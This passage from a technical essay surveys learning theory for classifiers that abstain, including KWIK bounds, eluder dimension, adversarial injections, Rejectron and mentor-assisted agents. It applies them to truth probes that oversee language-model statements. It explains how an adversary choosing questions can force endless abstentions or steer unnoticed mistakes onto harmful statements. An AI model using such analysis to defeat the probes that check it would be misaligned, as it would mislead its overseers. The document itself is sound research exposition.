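A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from the observations:

1. [0, 0, 0] costs 0 whatever the weights are.
2. [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so it must cost 3 − 1 = 2. The bottom path therefore costs 14, and the agent can rule it out without trying it.
3. [0, 0, 1] is not a sum of multiples of the observed lists. Its cost could be anything, so the learner outputs ⊥.
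4. The agent provisionally assumes that [0, 0, 1] costs nothing, which would make the top path cost 12. It takes that path and finds that the assumption was right.
5. The three observed lists now span all three dimensions, so the agent can calculate the cost of any edge, and it takes the top path from then on.

On each trip, the agent either takes an optimal path or crosses an edge that adds a dimension to the span of the edge vectors it has observed. With d weights, that span can grow at most d times, so the agent takes a suboptimal path at most d times.

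Optimism about the unknown suits an agent that can tolerate a longer walk. It would be a bad policy for a learner that classifies statements, which should ask for a label when it doesn't know the answer rather than answer "true" and find out later whether that was correct.

### Infinite sets with finite bounds

The path example has infinitely many possible weight lists, but when labels give exact values, the learner abstains at most d times, whatever the order of questions. The learner uses the same span condition as the English-to-database parser described earlier.

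Li and colleagues give a second example, in which the learner must state the distance from each question, a point in the plane, to an unknown point c. Suppose it abstains on (0, 0) and (6, 0), and both distances turn out to be 5. Then c is either (3, 4) or (3, −4). The learner can now answer 4 for (3, 0), and it can answer for every other point on the x-axis, because the two candidates are equally far from each of these points. For (3, 4) the candidates give 0 and 8, so it abstains for the third and last time. If all the later questions were on the x-axis instead, the learner could answer every one correctly without finding out which candidate is c.

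Noise makes these problems much harder. For a single coin, halving the error tolerance ε from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the number of abstentions from 185 to 738. Cutting the failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.001 has a smaller effect, raising the number from 185 to 381 when ε is 0.1.

For linear functions with noisy labels, the 2008 paper quotes a bound from Strehl and Littman of order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. Walsh and colleagues simplified the algorithm. Their learner measures its uncertainty, which shrinks in every direction for which it has labels, and abstains when its uncertainty about a new input exceeds a cut-off. For example, if the same input of length 1 arrives every time, the uncertainty after t labels is 1/(1 + t), so with a cut-off of 0.01 the learner abstains 99 times and then answers.

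Their conference paper claims that this reduces the number of abstentions by a factor of about d²/log² d. I would be cautious about that claim, because the proof sketch uses a standard inequality to add up the effects of past noise on a new question, and this step seems to require that the question not depend on the noise. An environment that has seen the noisy labels could choose a question on which the errors add up. The abstract of a refined technical report by Walsh and colleagues claims improvements only in computation and storage, and in 2015 *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* still gave the older bound. That survey also quotes a much smaller bound, of order d/ε², for an *oblivious* environment, which fixes all its questions in advance.

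The table shows the orders of magnitude for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, without constants or logarithms.

| Setting | Order of the bound | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values, any environment | d | 10 |
| Noisy values, questions fixed in advance | d/ε² | 1,000 |
| Noisy values, 2009 claim | d/ε⁴ | 100,000 |
| Noisy values, environment adapts to the labels | d³/ε⁴ | 10,000,000 |

Walsh and colleagues also tested their learner in a simulated stock-trading problem with six stocks, running each method 20 times for 250 steps. An agent that used their regression method to decide where to explore learned good behaviour fastest. Plain linear regression without deliberate exploration took longer, and regression with occasional random actions failed to find the correct model. The test is small, but it suggests that identifying where a learner lacks data is useful in practice as well as in worst-case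 proofs.

### Ten mistakes or 1,023 abstentions

In *mistake-bound learning*, which Littlestone introduced in the late 1980s, an adversary may again choose the questions, but the learner must answer all of them. The learner aims to limit its total number of mistakes.

Any KWIK learner for true-or-false questions can become a mistake-bound learner by guessing whenever it would have abstained. If it abstained at most B times, it now makes at most B mistakes. Mistake-bound learners can't be converted into KWIK learners with the same guarantee, and a KWIK learner may need to abstain far more often than a mistake-bound learner would err on the same problem.

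Suppose a learner starts with 1,024 hypotheses and answers with the majority of the survivors. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the survivors, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes. The unanimity rule may abstain 1,023 times on the same set. The difference is even larger for the singletons described earlier. With 20 binary digits, a learner that answers "false" until its first mistake makes at most one, because that mistake identifies the true hypothesis. A learner that must never err may abstain 1,048,575 times.

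Li and colleagues give the example of conjunctions, rules that require several conditions at once. Suppose an application is valid if it meets every condition in some unknown subset of 20. A mistake-bound learner can start by assuming that all 20 are required and answer "not valid" unless the application meets them all. Whenever it is wrong, the application was valid without some of the conditions, so the learner crosses those off. Each mistake removes at least one condition, which limits the learner to 20 mistakes. (The paper's figure is n + 1 for n conditions. The usual version also allows rules that require a condition to be absent, which accounts for the extra mistake.)

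Suppose a learner must never be wrong, all 20 conditions are required, and the environment sends only applications that meet exactly ten of them. Every application is then invalid. When a new combination arrives, the hypothesis that exactly those ten conditions are required still survives, because it correctly rejected all the earlier applications. It accepts this one and the true hypothesis rejects it, so the learner abstains. The same happens for each of the 184,756 possible combinations. Li and colleagues state the general gap more conservatively, as n + 1 mistakes versus a number of abstentions that grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2).

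A mistake-bound learner has to find out when it is wrong, which weakens the case for accepting ten mistakes to avoid a thousand abstentions. If nobody checks its answers, the majority vote of the five probes will be four to one that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon every time the question comes up. A KWIK learner needs labels only when it abstains, so its abstentions show when a label is needed. There is also no limit on when the mistake-bound learner makes its last mistake. It could come after a million correct answers and look no different from them.

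### Cut-offs that never settle

When questions are chosen rather than drawn at random, the learner may abstain forever, even for cut-offs on a line, the easiest infinite set in the previous section. With random questions, its average abstention rate on that set was at most 2 percent after 99 labels.

Suppose the true rule is "true for every number from 0.5 upwards", and the environment presents 0.6, 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, for which the correct answer is always "true". After the label on 0.51, a cut-off of 0.505 still survives, and it gives "false" for 0.501. After the label on 0.501, a cut-off of 0.5005 still survives, and it gives "false" for 0.5001. Infinitely many hypotheses remain after every label, even though each label removes infinitely many.

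Guessing instead of abstaining gives no finite mistake bound either when the cut-off can lie anywhere on a continuous line. For any fixed guessing strategy, an adversary can ask about the midpoint of the disputed stretch each time and choose the true cut-off so that every guess is wrong. However many questions the adversary asks, some cut-off fits all the resulting labels. If the cut-offs lie on a grid of 1,024 points, a learner can guess with at most ten mistakes, or avoid mistakes with at most 1,023 abstentions.

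### A score and its sign

A cut-off a can be written as a linear classifier. If the activation vector for each number x is (x, 1), a probe with weights (1, −a) gives it the score x − a, which is positive when x is above a. The endless sequence of disputed questions therefore exists for linear classifiers even in two dimensions.

This does not contradict the limit of d abstentions for linear functions, which is two here, because that limit assumes the learner receives a label each time it abstains. For example, the learner might ask about (0.6, 1) and (0.51, 1) and receive the true function's value each time.

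- If the labels are the exact scores 0.1 and 0.01, the learner has two equations in two unknowns. Their only solution is w = (1, −0.5), so the cut-off is 0.5 and the learner never abstains again.
- If the labels are "true" and "true", the learner knows only that both scores are positive. Every cut-off below 0.51 fits, and the next question at 0.501 is in dispute.

A person who checks a handbook can give the builder a trusted label of true or false for a statement, but not the score the true probe would assign it. The linear result requires those scores, so a builder with 4,096 activations per statement can't use it to promise at most 4,096 abstentions.

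One way round this is to treat "true" as 1 and "false" as −1 and apply the result for exact values. This keeps the bound of d but requires the much stronger assumption that the true probe scores exactly 1 on every true statement and exactly −1 on every false one. A probe that scores true statements anywhere from 0.2 to 7 classifies them all correctly but breaks this assumption, and the learner could then give wrong answers without abstaining.

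### The eluder dimension

In 2008, Li and colleagues left open whether a notion of dimension could give KWIK bounds, as other dimensions do for other kinds of learning. Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced a suitable one, the *eluder dimension*, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They were studying a different problem, in which a program chooses actions to earn reward.

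For true-or-false hypotheses, the eluder dimension is the length k of the longest list of questions x₁, …, xₖ such that the set contains a hypothesis h* and, for every i, a hypothesis hᵢ that agrees with h* on all the questions before xᵢ but disagrees with it on xᵢ. If such lists can be arbitrarily long, the dimension is infinite.

If the labels are correct, this is the largest number of times the unanimity rule can abstain. When the learner abstains on a question, the hypotheses that fit the earlier labels include the true one, h*, and at least one that disagrees with h* on that question. The questions on which it abstains therefore form a list of the required kind. Conversely, if h* is the true hypothesis and the environment asks the questions on such a list in order, the learner abstains on every one.

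A short argument shows that no infinite set has a finite bound.

1. Start with infinitely many hypotheses. At least two differ somewhere, so ask a question on which they disagree.
2. At least one of the two possible answers leaves infinitely many survivors. Make that answer the label.
3. The remaining hypotheses again disagree somewhere, so repeat this k times for any k.
4. Choose any survivor as the true hypothesis. It fits all k labels, and the learner had to abstain on all k questions.

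Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, proves that every infinite set of true-or-false hypotheses has infinite eluder dimension and relates the dimension to the number of hypotheses when the set is finite. The argument above gives one such relation, that K hypotheses allow at least log₂ K abstentions if each label keeps at least half of the survivors. For 1,024 hypotheses, the worst-case number of abstentions is therefore between 10 and 1,023.

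Software stores each weight with limited precision, so the set of linear probes on a computer is finite. But a probe with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible weight lists, so the limit of K − 1 is too large to be useful.

Disagreement can persist in two basic ways. In a star, whose size the star number measures, each hypothesis dissents on a different question. In the cut-off example, each hypothesis agrees with the true one up to some question and disagrees on all later ones. The set's *threshold dimension* is the length of the longest list of questions that its hypotheses can divide in this way. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) characterises the eluder dimension of true-or-false hypotheses by the star number and threshold dimension, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the eluder dimension is finite exactly when both of these are finite. Together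 with Hanneke's result, this means that every infinite set contains arbitrarily large stars or arbitrarily long sequences of cut-offs.

The number of hypotheses alone doesn't determine how much harm an adversary can do. All three sets in the table have 1,024 members.

| Hypotheses | Star number | Average abstention after 99 random labels, at most | Abstentions in the worst order, at most | Mistakes if the learner always answers, at most |
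|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on a grid | 2 | 2% | 1,023 | 10 |
| "False" to everything, or "true" to exactly one of 1,023 questions | 1,023 | no useful limit | 1,023 | 1 |
| Every combination of answers to ten questions | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10 |

The choice of questions matters most for the set of cut-offs. A builder who measured the abstention rate on random questions would find it very low and might wrongly expect it to stay low when users choose the questions.

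### Disagreement in scores and in decisions

Russo and Van Roy's definition also covers functions with numerical values, if small differences don't count as disagreement. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) states it with a tolerance γ. The function fᵢ must differ from the true one by more than γ on the new question, while its squared differences on the earlier questions add up to at most γ². For linear functions this dimension is finite, and *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) gives a bound that grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, d, and to the logarithm of 1/γ. When d is 10, γ is 0.1 and the weights and inputs have length at most 1, the bound is 337.

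This can fail if the functions change slightly. A *ReLU neuron*, used in many neural networks, computes a linear score and replaces negative results with zero. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that even a single ReLU neuron gives an eluder dimension exponential in the number of inputs. High-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are far apart, and a neuron can output zero for all but one of them, so the neurons behave much like singletons. The same text adds that the dimension can be too pessimistic, since a different algorithm can do better on this set of functions.

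Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, connect the eluder dimension to the star number and the disagreement coefficient. They study the *contextual bandit* problem, in which a program sees a situation, picks an action and observes the reward for that action only. For example, a news site chooses an article for each reader and sees whether the reader clicks. Their algorithm keeps a version space of reward functions and considers only actions that are best under at least one surviving function. If the same action is best under all of them, the algorithm takes it, much as under the unanimity rule.

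They show that the three measures come in a fixed order:

disagreement coefficient ≤ star number ≤ eluder dimension.

For true-or-false hypotheses, the star number is the coefficient's largest value over all distributions. The star number can't exceed the eluder dimension, because each hypothesis in a star must agree with the true one on all the other questions in the list, while an eluder sequence requires agreement only on the earlier ones. For numerical functions, *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* gives a looser bound on the coefficient, the square of the star number.

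Foster and colleagues also show that the relevant measure depends on how situations are chosen. They consider problems where the best action always beats the others by a fixed gap, and ask when the total reward lost grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, the logarithm is about 14, whereas the usual square-root rate gives 1,000. If situations are drawn at random from an arbitrary fixed distribution, a finite star number is necessary and sufficient for the logarithmic rate. If an adversary picks them, a weak form of the eluder dimension must be finite instead. A problem with a small star number and a huge eluder dimension, like the grid of cut-offs, can therefore be easy when situations are random but hard when an adversary picks them.

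Their results show the gap between scores and signs even when the situations are random. For linear reward functions in d dimensions, they prove that a disagreement coefficient based on numerical values is at most d on every distribution. A coefficient based only on which action looks best is bounded just for sufficiently regular distributions. In the two-arc example from the previous section, a line in the plane has three weights, counting the constant, so the coefficient for its scores is at most 3. The coefficient for its true-or-false answers is infinite, and the learner abstains on every new question.

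## Ways to abstain less often

Among rules that never err, none abstains less often than the unanimity rule. Abstaining less often therefore requires accepting some mistakes, making a stronger assumption, or both. The alternatives also differ in the feedback they need, and for truth probes the feedback requirement is often the harder one to meet.

### Allowing one mistake

With 1,000 hypotheses, a learner that requires unanimity may have to abstain 999 times. Sayedi and colleagues let the learner overrule small minorities of hypotheses at the risk of one mistake. Their rule for K hypotheses works as follows.

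1. Count the surviving hypotheses that answer "true" and those that answer "false". The smaller group is the minority.
2. If the minority has fewer than √K members, give the majority's answer. Otherwise abstain.
3. Observe the correct answer in either case, and remove every hypothesis that got it wrong.
4. After the first mistake, switch to the unanimity rule.

Before its mistake, the learner abstains only when both groups have at least √K members. Whichever answer is correct, the label then removes at least √K hypotheses, so this can happen at most K/√K = √K times. If the learner makes a mistake, the majority was wrong, so only the minority survives, with fewer than √K members. Under the unanimity rule, the learner then abstains fewer than √K more times. In total, it abstains fewer than 2√K times, or about 63 for 1,000 hypotheses.

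Adjusting the cut-off after each question lowers the total to about √(2K), or 45. Sayedi and colleagues take this idea from a puzzle in which someone with two identical eggs must find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With 100 floors, dropping the first egg from every tenth floor and then using the second egg for the floors in between can take 19 drops. Starting at floor 14 and going up by 13 floors, then 12, and so on, takes at most 14. A mistake is like breaking the first egg, since it leaves a short list to work through one item at a time.

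If the learner may make k mistakes, the general bound is (k + 1)K^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. For a million hypotheses, the bound is 2,000 abstentions with one mistake allowed and 300 with two. At ten minutes per check, 300 checks take 50 hours, compared with the eighty years calculated earlier for the unanimity rule.

Some hypothesis sets allow much simpler rules, as in the earlier problem where a valid application must meet every condition in an unknown subset of 20. Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm for an equivalent problem, which here keeps track of the conditions still undecided. When the known conditions don't settle the answer, it answers "not valid" if the application fails two or more undecided conditions and abstains if it fails only one. Each mistake rules out at least two conditions as requirements, and each abstention settles one condition. Twice the number of mistakes plus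 the number of abstentions is therefore at most 20, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, and at most 20 mistakes and abstentions combined.

Linear probes are harder because infinitely many can survive, so a learner can't count them. Sayedi and colleagues instead compare the volumes of surviving weight lists that give each answer. They also assume a *margin*, which means that if the true probe's weights and the activation vectors all have length 1, the true probe gives every question a score at least some γ away from zero. All probes with weights close enough to the true ones classify every question correctly, so the surviving volume can't shrink below a fixed size. A learner that always gives the answer with the larger volume at least halves the surviving volume with each mistake. With their construction, it makes at most d log₂(1 + √d/γ) mistakes in d dimensions, or about 50 when d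 is 10 and γ is 0.1. Abstaining when both volumes are large reduces the number of mistakes further. But the margin assumption excludes questions arbitrarily close to the true boundary, which the adversary used to keep the cut-offs in dispute forever.

### The exact trade-off for a given set

The general bound depends only on the number of hypotheses, but Zhang and Chaudhuri worked out the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for each particular set. Their *extended Littlestone dimension*, written here as E(V, k), is the largest total of mistakes and abstentions that an environment can force on a deterministic learner that starts with the set V and may make at most k mistakes. It extends the *Littlestone dimension*, the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee if it must always answer.

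For a finite set, one can calculate E(V, k) by working backwards. It is 0 when only one hypothesis remains. A disputed question splits V into two groups, V₁ (the hypotheses that answer "true") and V₀ (those that answer "false"). If k is at least 1, the learner compares three worst cases:

- Answering "true" and being wrong leads to a total of 1 + E(V₀, k − 1).
- Answering "false" and being wrong leads to 1 + E(V₁, k − 1).
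- Abstaining leads to 1 plus the larger of E(V₁, k) and E(V₀, k).

The learner chooses the option with the smallest total, and the environment picks the question that makes this total as large as possible. When k is 0, the learner can only abstain. With four cut-offs and no mistakes allowed, the total is 3. If one mistake is allowed, the environment's best question splits the cut-offs into two pairs, and every option gives a total of 2.

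Cut-offs are the worst case among all sets of the same size. The table compares the general bound with the exact result for 1,000 cut-offs.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions by the general bound, at most | Mistakes plus abstentions for 1,000 cut-offs, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 |

The first mistake makes by far the largest difference. With nine mistakes allowed, the learner can follow the majority every time and never abstain.

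But allowing a few mistakes doesn't always help. If the cut-off can lie anywhere on a continuous line, E(V, k) is infinite for every k. Zhang and Chaudhuri also consider rules that answer "true" to all but at most a fixed number of questions in an infinite collection. If there can be three exceptions, a learner allowed only two mistakes may still have to abstain an unlimited number of times, whereas one allowed three never needs to abstain, because it can answer "true" until it has found the exceptions.

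### Mistakes that nobody notices

With five probes, √5 is about 2.2, so the one-mistake rule overrules any minority of one or two. On the Great Wall statement, it gives the majority's wrong answer, "true". Unless somebody corrects it, it repeats that answer, as a mistake-bound learner would, and does not register that it has made its one allowed mistake.

Somebody therefore has to notice every mistake, or the limit on mistakes no longer holds. This is realistic for credit-card fraud if customers report charges they didn't make. It's much less realistic for truth probes, where someone would have to check the disputed statements the learner answered as well as those on which it abstained. Users wait for a label less often under this rule, but a person has to check just as many statements. In the worst case, 1,000 hypotheses still produce 999 disputed questions, each of which needs a label.

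The limit also counts all mistakes equally, regardless of how much harm they do. If the environment chooses the questions, it can arrange for the one allowed mistake to fall on the statement where it does the most harm.

### Ordinary questions mixed with hostile ones

The worst-case bounds assume that an adversary may choose every question, while the bounds on average abstention rates assume that all questions are random draws. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty study a mixture in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Ordinary questions come independently from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may insert, or *inject*, any number of its own. One run has T rounds:

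1. The adversary decides whether to inject a question, without seeing the random draw that would otherwise arrive.
2. The learner sees the question and answers or abstains. Nobody ever tells it which questions were injected.
3. The learner sees the correct label, whether or not it answered.

Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the question was ordinary. Abstaining on an injected question is free.

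The unanimity rule already does well for cut-offs. It makes no mistakes, and its abstentions on the adversary's endless sequence of 0.6, 0.51, 0.501 and so on no longer count against it. The earlier limit on abstentions for random questions still applies to the ordinary ones, because labels on injected questions can only shrink the disagreement region. Over a million rounds, the learner abstains on fewer than 29 ordinary questions on average.

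The unanimity rule abstains too often when the star number is infinite. Suppose the correct answer is "true" on at most two separate stretches of a line, and random questions almost never land in the second. The rule keeps abstaining on numbers outside the first stretch, since any of them might belong to the second. Goel and colleagues suggest answering whenever the nearest labelled numbers on both sides have the same label. The learner then makes at most two mistakes, because each mistake reveals a stretch it didn't know about. It abstains only near the ends of known stretches, and on ordinary questions the number of abstentions grows with the logarithm of T.

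Their general method works only if the distribution of ordinary questions is known. It uses ρₖ, the probability that the surviving hypotheses produce every possible combination of answers to k random questions. For k = 1, this is the abstention rate of the unanimity rule. The learner starts with k equal to the VC dimension, d, and proceeds as follows.

1. For each new question, calculate what ρₖ would become if the correct answer were "true", and what it would become if the answer were "false".
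2. If both values are at least 60 percent of the current ρₖ, abstain. Otherwise give the answer with the larger value.
3. Remove the hypotheses that the label contradicts.
4. When ρₖ falls to 1/Tᵏ or below, reduce k by one. When k reaches zero, switch to the unanimity rule.

Each mistake reduces ρₖ by at least 40 percent, which limits the number of mistakes at each value of k. Ordinary questions rarely make the learner abstain, because both values in step 2 can stay high only if the survivors can often give every combination of answers to k random questions and the new one. For a random new question, the probability of this is ρₖ₊₁, which is already very small by the time the learner reaches k. The method makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d ordinary questions on average.

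Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the first figure by combining all the ρₖ into one weighted sum. The builder chooses a positive number β, and the learner makes at most

d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3)

mistakes, with at most 2T/β abstentions on ordinary questions on average. For linear probes through the origin in ten dimensions, d is 10. Over a million questions, β = 1,000,000 gives at most 480 mistakes and an average of at most two ordinary abstentions. Setting β to 1,000 halves the limit on mistakes to 240 but allows 2,000 ordinary abstentions.

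### When the ordinary distribution is unknown

A learner that doesn't know the distribution can't calculate ρₖ, and can't safely estimate it from past questions because the adversary may have written most of them. Goel and colleagues found two methods for this case, one for sets of VC dimension 1 and one for rectangles whose sides are parallel to the axes. With both methods, mistakes and ordinary abstentions grow roughly with √T.

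*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) extended the result to every set with a finite VC dimension, as long as the adversary fixes its questions in advance. The combined total grows roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then reduced this to the order of √(dT), which is about 3,200 for d = 10 and a million questions, ignoring constant factors.

A learner can't do much better without more information. Edelman and Goel proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) that the total must grow at least as fast as √T for some sets, even when the VC dimension is 1. Blanchard and colleagues showed that the dependence on d is also unavoidable in general. Knowing the distribution therefore helps a lot, and a builder with a large collection of unlabelled statements from before any attack may come close to knowing it.

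If the adversary can react to the learner's answers, the known bounds are much weaker. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, a bound by Blanchard and colleagues includes the term p⁵ log⁵ T, where T is the number of questions. With ten dimensions and a million questions, that term alone is about 50 billion, so the bound gives no useful limit.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some of Goel and colleagues' original arguments and extends their approach for cut-offs to labels with random errors. Deciding when to update is difficult in this setting because one contradictory label no longer proves that a hypothesis is wrong.

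### What "free" abstention leaves out

Not counting abstentions on injected questions against the learner makes sense for a spam filter, where nobody minds if an attacker's messages wait. It makes less sense if every abstention goes to a person. If 900,000 of a million questions are injected, the learner may abstain on all 900,000 and still meet its guarantee.

In this protocol, a question can count as injected even when nobody means any harm. The users of the quiz site in the previous section want answers, but their questions don't come from the encyclopedia distribution, so the learner can abstain on all of them without penalty.

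The methods also need labels on the questions that the learner answers, though some versions work even if it never sees a label after abstaining. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a computer that predicts which branch of a program will run next and starts work on it early. The outcome soon shows whether the prediction was right. By contrast, a person overseeing truth probes usually gets labels only for the statements on which the probe abstains, because those are the ones that get checked.

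### Looking at the questions first

A builder sometimes has all the questions before any answers are due, as when checking a finished document. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses these unlabelled questions to decide where to abstain. The labelled examples come from one distribution, but the test questions can come from anywhere, and an adversary can choose them after inspecting the fitted classifier.

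Unlabelled test questions help because they show which disagreements between hypotheses matter. If a classifier gets even one question wrong, an adversary can repeat that question a thousand times. A learner that has already decided where to abstain can't respond, but one that sees the whole batch of test questions may notice that many of them fall where the training labels allow either answer.

Their algorithm, *Rejectron*, starts with n labelled examples, a batch of n test questions and an error limit ε.

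1. Fit one classifier, h, to the labelled examples.
2. Look for another hypothesis that agrees with h on every labelled example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the batch, counting only test questions that the learner still plans to answer.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree and repeat step 2. Otherwise, use h to answer the remaining questions.

When realizability holds, each hypothesis found in step 2 is a surviving hypothesis, so Rejectron abstains only on disputed questions, as the unanimity rule does. Unlike that rule, it ignores dissenters that would change few answers in the batch. Each repetition rules out more than a fraction ε of the test questions, so there are at most 1/ε repetitions. Each repetition needs only one additional fit to look for a dissenter. That fit trains a classifier on the labelled examples, duplicated many times to give them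 more weight, together with the test questions labelled opposite to h's answers.

The stopping rule limits errors. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, not counting abstentions, the true hypothesis would be a dissenter of the kind step 2 looks for, and the algorithm wouldn't have stopped. Rejectron never abstains on a labelled example, so it rarely abstains on fresh questions from the same distribution.

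Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the batch and the abstention rate on ordinary questions are both at most

√((2d/n) log₂(2n)) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

provided the builder sets ε to this value. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2 percent with a million labels and 17 percent with 10,000. With 300 labels it is about 80 percent, which is of no practical use. The algorithm may do better than its guarantee, but no method can avoid a rate of order √(d/n) in every case. When test questions come from the labelled distribution, ordinary learning achieves roughly d/n, so the ability to handle arbitrary test questions is expensive. More unlabelled questions can't make up for a shortage of labels, because the lower bound depends on whichever number is smaller.

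The builder also has to accept an error rate of up to ε, and those errors may fall on the most important questions. Suppose h is probe B, which tracks popular belief, and ε is 2 percent. In a batch of 1,000 statements with 300 popular errors, probe A disagrees with B on 30 percent of the batch, so the learner abstains on all 300. If the Great Wall statement is the only popular error, A disagrees with B on 0.1 percent, so the learner answers "true" unless a different dissenter makes it abstain. The unanimity rule would abstain in both cases.

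Rejectron also has no fixed limit on how often it abstains on the test batch, and it may have to abstain on nearly everything if the test questions are very different from the labelled ones. In a related version, the test questions are random draws from a second distribution. The abstention rate on them can exceed the rate on questions from the original distribution by at most the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of questions. If that distance is 0.3 and the original rate is 2 percent, the learner abstains on at most 32 percent of the new questions.

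Goldwasser and colleagues tested a variant that decides where to abstain without labels, using pairs of hypotheses that agree on the labelled distribution and disagree on the test questions. They trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters. One test set repeated letters that the classifier got wrong, and another mixed in capitals. The simplest version of their method was highly accurate on the letters it answered and abstained mostly on adversarial letters or capitals. The experiment was small, but it included the repeated-error attack, which defeats methods that don't use the test questions.

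This approach is useful for truth probes because it needs no labels on the test statements, so it can use statements nobody can check. However, one of the hypotheses still has to be right about all of those statements, and the builder needs either far more than a few hundred labels or a set of probes with a very small VC dimension. Uneven training data can also make abstentions fall mainly on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of classifiers that infer gender from faces and perform badly on dark-skinned people. In that case, they advise collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

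### Asking a mentor before acting

Optimistic exploration like Rmax's is unsafe when one action can cause permanent damage. Plaut, Zhu and Russell address this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and point out that most learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. In their setting, the agent can ask a supervisor for help instead of learning by trial and error alone.

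In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose actions can permanently change its situation. The agent may face infinitely many situations, so it can't ask its mentor about each one. They assume the agent can transfer knowledge between similar situations, so the mentor's answer about one also helps with others like it.

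Under this and other standard assumptions, they give an algorithm for which both the number of questions to the mentor and the agent's *regret* (the reward it loses compared with a benchmark) grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the agent asked √T questions in T steps, for example, it would ask 1,000 in a million steps and 10,000 in 100 million, so the share of steps on which it needed help would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percent.

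Low regret also limits the chance of an early catastrophe. Suppose the benchmark earns 1 unit of reward on each of a million steps, the agent can't earn more than the benchmark, and its expected regret is 1,000. If a catastrophe in the first half of the run ends all further reward, the agent loses at least 500,000 units relative to the benchmark. The probability of such a catastrophe is therefore at most 0.2 percent. This guarantee is weaker than the KWIK guarantee because it allows some risk from any cause, but it covers harm from the agent's actions, which a count of wrong answers doesn't measure.

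An overseer could use this approach where people know which actions are safe and similar situations call for similar actions. It is harder to use for judging whether statements are true. "Ethanol boils at 78 °C" and "Ethanol boils at 87 °C" differ only in the order of two digits, and a language model may well give them similar activations, yet only the first is true. Nearness in activation space is useful evidence only if activations separate true statements from false ones, which is what the builder wanted the probes to establish. The mentor must also know the answers, so this method can't extend the learner's knowledge to statements people can't judge, unless similarity to checked statements is enough to settle them.

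The table compares the four approaches. K is the number of hypotheses, d the VC dimension, T the number of questions and n the number of labels.

| Approach | Main assumptions | Feedback needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow k mistakes | One of K hypotheses is true; questions can come in any order | Labels after abstentions, and notice of every mistake | At most k mistakes and (k + 1)K^(1/(k+1)) abstentions |
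| Allow injected questions | One hypothesis is true; ordinary questions come from a fixed distribution | Labels on answered questions, and in some versions on all questions | With a known distribution, order d log T mistakes and on average at most two ordinary abstentions; with an unknown one and injections fixed in advance, order √(dT) of each; no limit on abstentions for injected questions |
| See test questions in advance | One hypothesis is true on both labelled and test questions | Labels on the n training examples only | Error rate on the test batch and abstention rate on ordinary questions both of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms; no fixed limit on abstentions for the test batch |
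| Ask a mentor | Knowledge carries over between similar situations; standard online learning assumptions | The mentor's help when the agent asks | Regret and number of requests both grow more slowly than T |

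## Wrong labels and a missing true hypothesis

Every guarantee so far assumes that the true hypothesis is among the survivors. It may be missing because a wrong label removed it or because the starting set never contained it. Wrong labels are the easier problem, since a builder can handle many of them by keeping hypotheses that disagree with a few labels. If the starting set never contained the true hypothesis, the learner may abstain less often and give wrong answers without warning.

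### Two wrong labels in a hundred

Suppose a checker has a 2 percent chance of getting each trusted label wrong, independently of the rest. Under the basic rule, the true probe survives 100 labels only if all of them are correct. The probability of that is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the builder will probably lose the true probe.

The builder can instead keep every probe that contradicts at most five of the 100 labels. The true probe then survives with a probability of about 98 percent, but more wrong probes survive too. A probe that errs on 3 percent of statements contradicts a label when either the probe or the label is wrong, but not both. This happens about 4.9 percent of the time, so the probe has a 64 percent chance of surviving. With perfect labels and the strict rule, its chance would have been 5 percent. Every extra survivor can disagree with the others on new questions, so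 the learner abstains more often.

More labels reduce this problem if the label errors are random. A probe that differs from the truth on a fraction p of statements contradicts a fraction 0.02 + 0.96p of the labels in the long run, so the true probe contradicts the fewest. With 1,000 labels and a tolerance of 30 contradictions, the true probe survives about 99 percent of the time, and the probe that errs on 3 percent of statements survives less than 1 percent.

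Having a second person check each label may be an easier solution. If two people each mislabel 2 percent of statements, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.04 percent. If somebody settles their disagreements correctly, even the strict rule keeps the true probe through 100 labels about 96 percent of the time.

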